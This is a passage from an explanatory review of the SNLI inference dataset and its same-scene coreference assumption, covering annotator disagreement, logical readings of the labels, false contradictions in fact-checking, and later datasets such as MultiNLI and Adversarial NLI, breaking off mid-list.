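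It is less clear whether such rules carry over to new sentences. In a follow-up paper, *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) tested the retrained InferSent on comparisons with nouns it had never seen. It got 82% right, and did about as well with random vectors in place of real words. But in another experiment, training a model on some phrases only in comparisons with "more" and "less" made it worse at handling those phrases in comparisons that differed only in word order. Its accuracy on these was 68%, compared with 96% for a model that had never seen the phrases.

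Extra training can also replace one bias with another. When Yanaka and colleagues added 36,000 monotonicity examples to MultiNLI, most of them downward, BERT's accuracy on downward pairs rose from 22.8% to 70.3%, while its accuracy on upward pairs fell from 82.7% to 76.0%. In a smaller experiment, training on only one direction raised accuracy in that direction and lowered it in the other. A model that had learned how "no" and "every" work shouldn't get worse at one direction when trained on the other.

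*SETI* (Fu and Frank, 2023) tested whether models can combine two inferences that they can already make separately. For example, if someone realises that a boy is jumping into the water, then a boy is jumping, and if a boy is jumping, a kid is jumping. A model that can make both inferences should therefore conclude that a kid is jumping if someone realises that a boy is jumping into the water. With "hopes" instead of "realises", the conclusion doesn't follow. Six language models did well when their training had included examples of combining such inferences, but scored 40 to 100 percentage points lower when it hadn't. Adding a few such examples then improved their scores greatly.

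The models therefore seem able to learn many of these patterns, though they often need to see the particular kind of combination first. Their failures are partly due to gaps in the training data, but SNLI does little to reveal them because its test pairs come from the same process as its training pairs. The kinds of sentence missing from the training set are mostly missing from the test set too, so a model that never learned to handle them can score almost as well as one that did.

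The newest of these experiments dates from 2023, and most used BERT or models of a similar size, so the failures they found are poor evidence about the leading systems of 2026. Researchers who still train models on SNLI don't necessarily rely on its test set. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) trained models on SNLI and MultiNLI, then used six test sets to measure how well the learning carried over. Three of the six were designed to defeat shortcuts. The study also removed every neutral pair, because datasets can follow different labelling policies.

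## Why does SNLI assume that both sentences describe the same scene?

SNLI makes this assumption because hardly any two everyday sentences contradict each other without it. Take "A man is sleeping" and "A man is running". At almost any moment both are true, since some man somewhere is asleep and another is running. In logical notation, where ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∧ means "and", the two sentences together amount to

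$$\exists x\,(\text{man}(x) \wedge \text{sleeping}(x)) \;\wedge\; \exists y\,(\text{man}(y) \wedge \text{running}(y))$$

Here x and y can be different men. If both sentences are about one man m at one time t, they amount to

$$\text{sleeping}(m,t) \wedge \text{running}(m,t)$$

which can't be true. The label therefore changes from neutral to contradiction depending on who "a man" is, and neither sentence settles that.

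### Boats, a tourist and a sandwich

Bowman and colleagues explain the problem with a few invented pairs. In one pair, the first sentence is "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean", and the second is the same except that "Atlantic" replaces "Pacific". The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking, but neutral if there could be two. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" if the city is New York, but the pair is neutral if it could be some other city. They argue that each such pair has a single correct label only if the whole corpus follows one policy.

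Either policy has a drawback. If the two sentences may describe different events, according to the SNLI paper, the only contradictions left are between sentences that make broad universal claims, such as "No boat has ever sunk in the Pacific". This is slightly too strong, because some events can happen only once. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) gives the example of one sentence that puts President Kennedy's assassination in Texas and another that puts it in Washington. These contradict each other even if we don't assume that both sentences describe the same event. But captions describe unnamed people doing common things, so this exception rarely applies to them.

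If the two sentences must be about the same event, unrelated sentences become contradictions. Bowman and colleagues pair a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court with "I had a sandwich for lunch today". These can't describe the same event, so the pair would have to be labeled a contradiction, although nobody would normally see a conflict.

Entailment depends less on this assumption. If men are playing soccer, then some men are playing a sport, whether or not the speaker of the second sentence had other men in mind. The tourist pair is different because "the city" has to refer to a particular city. The assumption therefore mostly affects the boundary between neutral and contradiction.

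### An older default

The assumption that both sentences describe the same scene predates SNLI. De Marneffe and colleagues, including Manning, who later helped create SNLI, were building a program to find contradictions in news and other texts. They counted two sentences as contradictory if they were extremely unlikely to be true at the same time. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" counted as a contradiction, even though each could have sold the other a boat.

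"Finding Contradictions in Text" also required both texts to be about the same event, and treated matching noun phrases as referring to the same thing unless there was clear evidence against it. In one of its examples, the first text is about a woman who stabbed her partner because she didn't want to watch a football match, and the second is "A woman passionately wanted to watch the game". These could be two different women, but a reader who saw the sentences together would probably assume they were the same person.

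In 2008, the assumption that both texts describe the same scene was only a default, and evidence could override it. For example, one text gives the diameter of Pluto's moon as about 25 miles, and another gives Titan's as 5,100 km. The two texts don't contradict each other because they describe different moons. A report of five Iraqi soldiers killed near Beiji on a Friday also doesn't contradict a report of three killed near Adhaim on a Saturday. Such attacks were so frequent that the reports were probably about different ones.

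The program had a separate step for discarding pairs about different events. On one test set, this step raised the share of reported contradictions that were correct from 55.1% to 61.9%, but lowered the share of all contradictions that the program found from 32.9% to 31.7%. Deciding whether two texts were about the same event was therefore part of the task, and it required some knowledge of the world. SNLI removes this part of the task by assuming that both sentences in every pair describe the same scene.

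### SICK without the assumption

SICK shows what can happen when nobody tells annotators whether to assume that both sentences describe the same scene. Its sentences also came from captions, but *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (Kalouli, Buis and colleagues, 2019) points out that its annotators didn't know this. They had one example of each label and no strict definitions. They labeled the pair "A woman is carrying a bag" and the same sentence with "not" added as neutral, presumably because they thought of two women.

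SICK's creators noticed the problem. In his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations*, Bowman (2016) quotes their example of a woman in an Egyptian headdress and a woman in an Indian headdress. Annotators didn't see a contradiction, since one scene could easily include both women. The creators suggested that grammatical cues, or possibly pictures, could encourage people to treat the two women as one.

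About 14% of SICK's pairs are contradictions. The catalogue record for *The SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) dataset for relatedness and entailment* lists 5,595 neutral pairs, 2,821 entailments and 1,424 contradictions. The rules for rewriting and pairing the sentences also affected these numbers, so the lack of a same-scene convention may explain only part of the shortage of contradictions. SNLI avoided this shortage by having workers write one contradiction for every caption.

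### How the caption task imposes it

SNLI's instructions never mention coreference, but they imply it. Annotators had to write another caption for the same photo. In the worked example, the sentence about pets on a couch is definitely false only if the pets are the running dogs from the original caption, at the same moment.

A shared photo doesn't resolve every question of coreference, as the two headdresses show. In a footnote, Bowman and colleagues admit that these issues are "not completely solved, but greatly mitigated". Their example is the caption "A dog is lying in the grass". The photo could contain a second dog, but a worker can safely assume that it is mainly of this one and probably shows no other, so a sentence about a dog doing something else will contradict the caption.

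The annotators seem to have had little trouble with this assumption. Bowman and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, so agreement was highest for contradiction, the label that depends most on the assumption. Many of the contradictions are also blatant, which would raise agreement too.

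### The dog in the pool

Kalouli and colleagues found an SNLI pair labeled as a contradiction whose premise is "A young boy in a field of flowers carrying a ball" and whose hypothesis is "dog in pool". They consider the label a mistake because nothing in the second sentence corresponds to anything in the first, and they think contradictions should require coreference.

The label is defensible under SNLI's instructions, though, because workers had to assume that both sentences describe the same photo, even when the sentences have nothing in common. If a photo shows a boy in a field of flowers, "dog in pool" is a false caption for it. Kalouli and colleagues instead apply the 2008 rule, under which two sentences can conflict only if they are about the same event.

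SNLI contains other pairs like this one. Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, looked for captions where all the annotators had agreed with the intended labels of all three hypotheses, and found 19. One describes two teams playing lacrosse, and its contradiction is "Swimmers race to the finish". Another describes a performer sitting on a stage, and its contradiction is about jugglers entertaining children.

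Assuming that both sentences describe the same scene makes contradictions very easy to write. Many SNLI hypotheses describe people sleeping, and these contradict their captions only because the sleeping people are assumed to be the people in the captions. The assumption probably contributed to the annotation artifacts, since it let workers reuse the same few contradictions.

Models can learn to label unrelated sentences as contradictions. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, trained three strong models on a Hebrew translation of MultiNLI and tested them on neutral pairs from another dataset, in which the two sentences came from different documents. The models labelled 59% to 75% of these pairs as contradictions, up from 2% to 3% before the training.

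### Can better instructions settle it?

Kalouli and colleagues tried to write clearer instructions. They had twelve graduate students label 224 SICK pairs in both directions, with three students judging each direction. The students had to imagine that the first sentence was a picture's caption and all they knew about the picture. If one sentence described a man in red pants walking and the other described a man in red pants running, they had to assume that both sentences were about the same man and the same event.

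The students still disagreed about what counts as a contradiction. One pair described two sumo wrestlers fighting and a man riding a water toy. The intended label was neutral, but the pair was labeled a contradiction, with the explanation that "the subjects and activities are completely different". The instruction to treat the caption as everything they knew may have encouraged this, since a caption that covers the whole picture rules out a man on a water toy.

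Others made the opposite mistake. One student judged that a girl having a tattoo removed from her hand could be getting another one there at the same time. The students agreed 62% of the time on pairs where it was hard to tell whether the people or events were the same, and 77% of the time on the rest.

A smaller follow-up, Kalouli, Real and colleagues, in *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, compared these instructions with SNLI's. Nine students in three groups labelled the same 100 pairs, half from SICK and half from SNLI. The researchers had chosen 50 pairs that they considered clear-cut and 50 that they considered controversial because of coreference, vague definitions or similar problems. These are the agreement scores:

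| Instructions | Clear-cut pairs | Controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI's wording | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| Improved wording | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| Only a brief description of the labels | 50.8 | 38.9 |

The researchers conclude that SNLI's instructions leave much room for interpretation. They may be right, but the improved wording gained only 0.6 points on the controversial pairs. The difference looks larger, 35.3 against 20.6, when each group's own difficulty ratings determine which pairs are controversial, but those two scores aren't directly comparable because the groups picked out different pairs, 14 in one case and 20 in the other. It is clearer that both sets of instructions worked much better than a brief description of the labels.

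### Disagreement in MultiNLI

The best count of how often coreference causes disagreement comes from MultiNLI, not SNLI. Jiang and de Marneffe chose MultiNLI because its texts and inferences are more varied than those of caption datasets. They examined 450 pairs on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed. Another team had since given each of these pairs to 100 new annotators. Jiang and de Marneffe also examined 60 pairs on which no three of the original annotators had agreed.

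They identified ten sources of disagreement and sorted them into three groups: unclear sentences, gaps in the instructions, and annotators' habits. The three gaps in the instructions concern coreference, temporal reference (the time at which the hypothesis should be true), and hypotheses that are questions, which can't be true or false.

One premise is about a building that Jahangir's wife, Nur Jahan, built for her father, who served as Mughal Prime Minister. The hypothesis is that Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister. This is a contradiction if there was only one such prime minister, but neutral if the two men could have served at different times. Of the 100 annotators, 45 chose neutral, 31 contradiction and 24 entailment. Those who chose entailment may have misread the sentence, so coreference probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

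Time causes similar trouble. Another example pairs a premise about a park that opened in 1935 and was named after Corbett following India's independence with the hypothesis "The park used to be named after Corbett". The answers split almost evenly, with 36 for entailment, 34 for neutral and 30 for contradiction. "Used to" suggests that the park has since changed its name, and the answer also depends on the time from which one judges the sentence.

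Coreference played a part in 75 of the 450 pairs, or about one in six, which made it the third most common source of disagreement. Temporal reference played a part in only 12. These pairs were already disputed, so both shares are probably lower in MultiNLI as a whole. In 11 of the 75 coreference pairs, most annotators still settled on one interpretation, with at least 80 of the 100 choosing the same label.

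Because SNLI's captions describe photos, a worker seldom has to ask when a caption should be true. MultiNLI's telephone calls and government reports may cover several people and many years, so it isn't always obvious which people and which period the two sentences are supposed to share.

### Three readings of the labels

Blanck and colleagues compare three possible logical readings of SNLI's labels. In their notation, a is the premise, b is the hypothesis, ¬ means "not", □ means "in every possible situation" and ◇ means "in at least one possible situation". On all three readings, a pair is neutral if it is neither an entailment nor a contradiction.

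| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | a → b | a → ¬b |
| Strict conditional | □(a → b) | □(a → ¬b) |
| Existential import | ◇a ∧ □(a → b) | ◇a ∧ □(a → ¬b) |

The material conditional "a → b", the "if" of elementary logic, is false only when a is true and b is false. Some earlier papers used it to define the labels, with entailment as "premise → hypothesis" and contradiction as "premise → not hypothesis". This can't work, because no pair would ever be neutral. If the premise is true, the pair is an entailment when the hypothesis is true and a contradiction when it is false. If the premise is false, both conditionals are true, so both labels apply.

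Under the strict conditional, a pair is an entailment if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true, instead of only in the actual situation. The neutral label now has a use, because a hypothesis can be true in some of those situations and false in others. But a premise that can't be true, such as "A square is round", both entails and contradicts every hypothesis, because there are no situations to check.

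Existential import removes this oddity by requiring that the premise be possible. An impossible premise is then neutral towards every hypothesis, and every pair gets exactly one label. Blanck and colleagues expected this reading to fit SNLI best. SNLI's premises are captions of real photos, so the scenes they describe must be possible, and the training data has no examples of what should follow from an impossible premise.

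The readings lead to different rules about how labels fit together. On the strict reading, if a contradicts b, then b contradicts a, because the two can't both be true. With existential import, this fails if b is impossible, because b as a premise is then neutral towards a. A weaker rule always holds: if a contradicts b, then b doesn't entail a.

To test such rules, the researchers needed sentences that appear both as a hypothesis and as a premise. They gave SNLI hypotheses to a version of the language model DeepSeek-R1, along with nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received. The model wrote three new hypotheses for each one. The researchers then replaced 75,000 SNLI training pairs with pairs made this way and trained a RoBERTa-based model on the modified dataset.

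They then swapped or chained sentences to make new pairs, and checked whether the model's answers followed the rules. The table covers only cases where the model labelled the original pairs correctly. A dash means the reading makes no prediction.

| Original pairs | New pair | Strict reading predicts | Model agrees | Existential import predicts | Model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a contradicts b | b, then a | contradiction | 79.5% | not entailment | 99.6% |
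| a entails b, b contradicts c | c, then a | contradiction | 74.3% | not entailment | 99.9% |
| a entails b | b, then a | – | – | not contradiction | 97.6% |
| a is neutral towards b | b, then a | not contradiction | 91.3% | – | – |
| a contradicts b, b is neutral towards c | c, then a | not entailment | 99.5% | – | – |
| a entails b, b entails c | a, then c | entailment | 96.8% | entailment | 96.8% |

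Blanck and colleagues conclude that existential import fits the model's answers better, but say the contributions of the two readings can't yet be fully separated.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the first two rows. In those rows the strict reading predicts one exact label, while existential import only rules out one of the three. A model that answered "neutral" every time would score 0% on the first prediction and 100% on the second. The readings also differ only when a sentence is impossible, and few SNLI hypotheses are. "A man is sleeping" may be the wrong caption for a photo, but it describes something possible. If b is possible, both readings predict that the swapped pair is a contradiction. The model answered "neutral" for 20.1% of the swapped contradictions, and nearly all of those answers are evidence against both readings.

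Coreference may better explain many of them. Blanck and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs that the model had labelled neutral and 50 that it had labelled contradiction. In 25 of the neutral pairs, but only 8 of the contradiction pairs, the swap had produced a premise with "the man" and a hypothesis with "a man", or something similar. In English, "a man" after "the man" usually introduces somebody new. The model may have labelled these pairs neutral because the wording suggested two different men.

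None of the readings includes the coreference assumption. If "A man is sleeping" means only that some man is asleep, it is neutral towards "A man is running" on both the strict reading and existential import. To get SNLI's label, one first has to assume that both sentences are about the same man. Blanck and colleagues treat each sentence as having one fixed meaning, and acknowledge that this is a simplification. They also leave for later work the assumption behind the dog in the pool, which is that a caption describes its scene fully enough for anything unrelated to be false. They call this SNLI's implicit closed-world assumption.

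### A rule or a fault?

Every NLI dataset needs a rule for deciding whether two sentences refer to the same people, things and events. SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same scene, which is reasonable for captions and roughly matches how people read two sentences together. Under this rule, a model is correct to label the sentences about boats sinking in the Pacific and the Atlantic as a contradiction.

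*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls relying on people's judgements "entailment by democracy". The paper considers this reasonable for studying how people draw conclusions in everyday language, but adds that it gives no independent standard for deciding whether an inference is correct. Five votes for contradiction show how people applied SNLI's instructions to the lacrosse players and the swimmers, but not that the two sentences conflict in any stricter sense.

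Negru and colleagues are right that SNLI's labels assume shared participants and concepts, but this is a fault only if someone treats the score as a measure of an ability that this assumption leaves out, such as recognising that two reports from Iraq are about different attacks. Fact checking depends on this ability, because a sentence about one event can't refute a claim about another.

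## What goes wrong when SNLI's convention is applied to other text?

Models trained on SNLI tend to find contradictions between unrelated sentences. This does no harm on SNLI's own test set, where both sentences always describe the same scene. But a fact-checking system compares a claim with text from other sources, much of which is unrelated to the claim.

The first sign came in the paper that introduced SNLI, where Bowman and colleagues trained an LSTM only on SNLI and tested it on SICK. It scored 46.7%, while always answering "neutral" would have scored about 57%. The LSTM labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. Bowman and colleagues suggested that the two labelling tasks might have been presented differently, which fits the fact that SICK's annotators didn't know the sentences were captions.

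A low score on another dataset doesn't show that the convention is at fault, because models often do worse on unfamiliar text. Williams and colleagues found that ESIM scored only 60.7% on SNLI when they trained it on MultiNLI, compared with 86.7% when they trained it on SNLI, although both corpora assume a shared situation. Some of SICK's labels are also doubtful. *MonaLog* (2019) reports that researchers who checked 3,016 SICK pairs by hand changed 409 labels, though they had picked many of those pairs because they looked suspect. Better evidence against the convention is that the LSTM mislabeled neutral pairs as contradictions.

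Ten years later, stronger models had much the same trouble with SICK. Negru and colleagues report that a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scored 56.6% on it, no better than always answering "neutral". The same model scored 90.6% when trained on SICK itself.

### Claims and unrelated Wikipedia sentences

The most detailed study of the problem is *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which calls the coreference assumption "reference determinacy". Its example is the SNLI pair about a race car and a man on a lonely road, which would be neutral if the sentences were about different roads.

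To see what happens without the assumption, they took claims from FEVER and VitaminC, two fact-checking datasets, and used keyword search to find ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. A RoBERTa model trained on several NLI datasets then compared the claim with every sentence in those passages. Most of the passages came from pages about something else, so their sentences should rarely have supported or contradicted the claim. On FEVER, RoBERTa still labeled far more sentences from these unrelated pages as contradictions than as entailments, whether the claim was true or false.

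The researchers then drew a random sample of the pairs in which the sentence came from the wrong page and RoBERTa had answered "entailment" or "contradiction". They labelled 1,143 of these pairs themselves, and called the result RefNLI:

| Label | Meaning | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | The sentence can't support or contradict the claim, whatever it refers to | 905 |
| ambiguous | The answer depends on whom or what the sentence refers to | 135 |
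| contradiction | Both are probably about the same thing, and the claim is unlikely to be true | 66 |
| entailment | Both are probably about the same thing, and the sentence fully supports the claim | 37 |

One claim is that Sabbir Khan debuted as a director in 2001, but in the Wikipedia sentence "he" debuted in 2009. The label is ambiguous because the two contradict each other only if "he" is Khan. Another claim is that Wales has a large region rich in coal, and the paired sentence is about possible deposits of rare-earth elements in an unnamed place. Coal isn't a rare-earth element, so the pair is neutral even if the place is Wales. RoBERTa classified both pairs as contradictions.

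When three of the researchers labelled 102 claims independently, they agreed well (0.83 on Fleiss' kappa), but they still needed their own conventions. Their guidelines were to ignore tense, to treat a claim without a date as if someone had made it just after the event in the Wikipedia sentence, and to count a pair as ambiguous if the sentence gave only a surname and nothing else identified the person.

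### Many alarms, few of them right

Chen and colleagues trained T5-large, a medium-sized language model, on five datasets separately and in various combinations, then tested each version on RefNLI. The published scores cover 1,008 pairs and exclude the 135 ambiguous ones.

They report two measures for each label. Recall is the share of the pairs with that label that the model finds, and precision is the share of the model's answers with that label that are right. The version trained only on SNLI found 62 of the 66 contradictions, but the published percentages imply that it answered "contradiction" 738 times:

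$$\text{recall} = \frac{62}{66} = 93.9\% \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{62}{738} = 8.4\%$$

The model's contradiction labels were hardly more informative than those of a program that always answers "contradiction", which would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 6.5%. Of the 905 neutral pairs, the model labelled only 199 correctly and called about three quarters contradictions.

Precision also depends on how rare the label is. If RefNLI had as many contradictions as non-contradictions, the same error rates would give a precision of about 57%. But contradictions are usually rare among the sentences that a fact-checking search returns.

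These are the results for several training sets, along with those for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general-purpose language model that received eight worked examples in its prompt:

| Model and training data | Contradiction: precision | Contradiction: recall | Neutral: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, SNLI | 8.4% | 93.9% | 22.0% |
| T5, MultiNLI | 10.9% | 93.9% | 42.2% |
| T5, FEVER | 6.3% | 13.6% | 66.7% |
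| T5, Adversarial NLI | 19.0% | 90.9% | 67.0% |
| T5, VitaminC | 19.6% | 83.3% | 67.4% |
| T5, all five | 15.8% | 92.4% | 53.9% |
| T5, all except SNLI | 17.4% | 90.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 36.8% | 59.1% | 90.5% |

A model can avoid some false contradictions by answering "contradiction" only when it is very confident. How much this helps depends on whether it gives real contradictions higher scores than other pairs. Given a random real contradiction and a random pair of another kind, the SNLI-trained model scores the contradiction higher 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The MultiNLI-trained model does so 88% of the time, and the model trained on Adversarial NLI 92%. Stricter thresholds would therefore help those two models more than the SNLI-trained one.

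Gemini raised far fewer false alarms but missed 27 of the 66 contradictions. By the published figures, its overall accuracy was about 88%, slightly below the 90% from always answering "neutral". According to the paper's abstract, both kinds of model produce over 80% false contradictions and over 50% false entailments, but only 63% of Gemini's contradiction labels and 43% of its entailment labels were wrong.

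RefNLI exaggerates how often models would make these mistakes in practice. It contains only pairs that RoBERTa had labelled as entailments or contradictions, so RoBERTa would get every neutral pair wrong, and other models with similar training will probably repeat many of its errors. Because the set leaves out the unrelated sentences that RoBERTa correctly labelled neutral, an SNLI-trained model would probably recognise more than 22% of the unrelated sentences that an ordinary search returns.

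### How much of this is SNLI's fault?

Removing SNLI from the mixture of five datasets raised neutral recall from 54% to 64%, but removing MultiNLI instead raised it to 72%, so the gain may not reflect a problem specific to SNLI. Removing Adversarial NLI raised it to 71%, even though the model trained on Adversarial NLI alone was one of the best. VitaminC was the only dataset whose removal lowered neutral recall.

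Chen and colleagues consider Adversarial NLI the most useful of the five for recognising contradictions. They note that its annotation arguably enforced the shared-context assumption the least, but say the datasets differ in too many other ways to support a firm conclusion. One obvious difference is the type of text. SNLI consists of captions, so the T5 model trained on it had no practice at comparing encyclopedia sentences. MultiNLI makes the same assumption but has much more varied text, and the model trained on it recognised almost twice as many neutral pairs as the SNLI model.

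Contradictions may also be harder to learn. Chen and colleagues trained six models on MultiNLI and tested them on its own development set, where the assumption holds. All six did worse on contradictions than on the other two labels.

A more direct test is to remove the training pairs whose labels seem to depend on the assumption. Chen and colleagues tried this with a simple filter based on word overlap, which they measured by Jaccard similarity:

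$$J = \frac{\text{number of distinct words in both sentences}}{\text{number of distinct words in either sentence}}$$

They removed every entailment and contradiction pair with a similarity of 0.15 or less from the mixture, then resampled the neutral pairs to keep the labels balanced. The race-car pair shares only the word "a" out of 17 distinct words, so its similarity is 0.06 and the filter removes it.

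The filter is crude. The two sentences about boats sinking in the Pacific and the Atlantic share six of their eight distinct words, so their similarity is 0.75. The filter would keep them as a contradiction, although their label depends entirely on the assumption. It would remove "Two dogs are running through a field" and "There are animals outdoors", which have a similarity of 0.10 if punctuation is ignored, although the first sentence entails the second whether or not the speaker has the same dogs in mind.

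The filter still raised neutral recall from 54% to 69% and the precision of contradictions from 15.8% to 20.3%. The model made about 220 false contradictions instead of 326, but missed five more real contradictions. (The paper's entailment figures for this experiment contain copying errors.) The improvement supports the idea that the training data causes some of the problem, but perhaps not through the assumption alone. The filter left the neutral pairs in place, so any remaining training pair with very little overlap was neutral. The model may have learned to label such pairs neutral instead of checking whether the two sentences are about the same thing.

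The paper also argues that unclear reference explains some of the disagreement between human annotators. The researchers examined 500 SNLI pairs with 100 votes each and found ambiguous references in about 47%. They conclude that people distinguish contradiction from neutral better when the reference is clear, but the table in the published version shows the opposite. The correlation between votes for the two labels is −0.61 for the ambiguous pairs and −0.23 for the clear ones, where −1 means perfect agreement on the distinction. The MultiNLI results have the same problem, so this part of the paper is poor evidence either way.

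### GPT-4o and the gift bag

Negru and colleagues noticed a similar error in GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task. They asked four people to rate its explanations for 20 SICK pairs. Six of the explanations relied on the wrong assumption that both sentences described the same situation. In one pair, the premise was "A dog has its head inside a red and green gift bag", and the hypothesis was that "the red and brown dog" was not digging its nose inside a holiday gift bag. GPT-4o labeled this pair a contradiction, but the sentences could be about two different dogs.

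Six out of 20 can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the researchers chose the pairs by whether RoBERTa got them right with and without their editing method, with five pairs for each of the four possible outcomes. The example is also debatable, since "the dog" after "a dog" usually refers to the same dog in ordinary English, so many people would probably agree with GPT-4o.

Negru and colleagues suspect that SNLI leaked into GPT-4o's training data, since the dataset had been public for about a decade. That is possible, but GPT-4o could also have learned to assume that two sentences are about the same thing from other NLI datasets in its training data, or from ordinary writing, where neighbouring sentences usually are. De Marneffe and colleagues treated this as the default reading in 2008, before SNLI existed.

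MultiNLI kept SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same situation or event, although Negru and colleagues say that "more recent datasets such as SICK and MNLI" have removed it. SICK is a year older than SNLI, and its creators left the question open. MultiNLI's instructions for non-fiction text asked for sentences that were definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect "about the situation or event in the line". Williams and colleagues had doubted that such a prompt could work for abstract writing like government documents, and were surprised when annotators agreed about as often as they had on SNLI. Kalouli (2020), in *NLI Data and Annotation*, lists coreference as the main problem that SICK shares with SNLI and MultiNLI.

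This mistake affects how Negru and colleagues interpret their results. GPT-4o's explanations got an average rating of 92.5% on MultiNLI and 62.5% on SICK, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4o had seen MultiNLI's development set. It may well have, but a model that assumes a shared situation will also agree with MultiNLI's labels more often than with SICK's, even if it has never seen either dataset.

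### The prompt matters too

A later study shows how much the instructions can matter. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that warns users when their documents contradict each other. The system uses GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, with two prompts. The first has the model find claims about the same thing and the same period before it looks for disagreement, and includes eight examples, some involving unclear identity. With this prompt, the model flagged 19 of 150 neutral SICK pairs (13%) as conflicts.

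The second prompt was meant to be stricter. It requires the same entity, period and attribute, and values that can't both be true, but gives only four examples. With it, the model flagged 49% of the neutral pairs. The model was the same both times, so any leak of SNLI into its training data can't explain the difference, though a leak could help explain why the model needs such careful instructions.

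Even the better prompt produced many false alarms on FEVER. The model flagged 31% of the claims with insufficient evidence, compared with 11% of the claims the evidence supported.

*LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, describes a related error. Without an explicit rule, a model treats evidence that doesn't mention a claim as evidence against it. The project's prompt therefore includes the rule that such claims are never "refuted", with three worked examples. The lack of a mention can be a good reason to reject a photo caption like "dog in pool", but an encyclopedia page leaves out too much for an omission to count against a claim.

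Some false alarms have causes other than SNLI's convention. *CLASH* (2026) describes a system that uses GPT-5 mini to look for contradictions between policy documents. Its first stage finds 92% to 100% of the contradictions, but only 9% to 36% of the pairs it flags actually contradict each other. The false alarms are partly deliberate, since the designers told the model to keep uncertain pairs for a second check. Policies also often state a rule in one clause and an exception in the next, so a clause read without the surrounding text may seem to contradict another document.

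*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) includes the test of newer models closest to RefNLI. The test paired 300 real claims only with evidence that people had written for other claims on related topics. The two models tested, both open models from 2026, could answer that there wasn't enough information, and usually did. Qwen 3.5 9B still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 21. Both are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

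Pavlíček and colleagues warn that these verdicts aren't all mistakes, because a model may have learned the answer in training and some of the evidence may happen to be relevant. But most of the verdicts were "refuted" (32 of the smaller model's 43 and 14 of the larger model's 21), even though the sample contained equal numbers of supported and refuted claims. The models therefore leaned towards contradiction here too, though false claims may simply be easier to recognise from memory.

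## Have later test sets avoided these faults?

Later test sets have avoided some of these faults, but none has avoided them all. MultiNLI covers far more kinds of language than SNLI, but models can still guess many of its labels from the hypothesis alone. They can guess fewer this way in Adversarial NLI, which has also stayed difficult for longer, but people wrote its examples to fool particular models, which makes scores harder to interpret. Attempts to clean up SNLI itself, or to change how people write the sentences, have mostly had disappointing results.

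### MultiNLI

Williams and colleagues wanted MultiNLI to have more varied language and leave models more room to improve, and at first it did both. Models scored about 15 points lower on it than on SNLI. Noisier labels don't explain the gap, because individual annotators agreed with the gold label 88.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% on SNLI. MultiNLI's premises are longer, averaging 22 words instead of 14, and fewer of its hypotheses are just the premise with some words deleted (0.9% instead of 2.5%).

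The kinds of language that SNLI lacked don't seem to be the main source of MultiNLI's difficulty. ESIM scored about 72% on MultiNLI as a whole, 72% on pairs with modal verbs, and 71% on those with belief verbs or time terms. If these pairs had tested abilities that ESIM lacked, it should have scored lower on them. Either it had those abilities or, more likely, it could label most of the pairs without them. It scored lowest, at 69%, on pairs with comparatives and superlatives.

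MultiNLI's writers worked in much the same way as SNLI's and left similar clues. Gururangan and colleagues found that fastText, given only the hypotheses, labelled 53.9% of the pairs correctly in the five genres it had trained on and 52.3% in the other five. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. The clues work almost as well in unfamiliar genres, so most of them probably come from the writers' habits and not from the topics. By the same calculation, clues reveal about 30% of MultiNLI's labels, compared with half of SNLI's. But the gap between Easy and Hard pairs was slightly wider than on SNLI, with DIIN scoring 87.6% on MultiNLI's Easy pairs and 64.1% on its Hard ones.

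MultiNLI also kept the coreference assumption. By 2019, RoBERTa scored 91% on it, which left little room for improvement. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 MultiNLI items that Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 405B was counted as getting wrong, and found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 people had chosen the same "wrong" label as the model.

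### Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, tried to build a test that would stay difficult. Their dataset, ANLI for short, came from three rounds of a contest between people and models. Each round worked like this:

1. A crowd worker received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis to fit.
2. A model judged the pair, and the worker saw how probable it considered each label.
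3. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to a limit of five tries in the first round and ten in the later ones.
4. If the model was wrong, the worker explained why it might have failed, and two other people checked the label. A third person stepped in if they disagreed.
5. The researchers trained a stronger model on the new pairs and started the next round.

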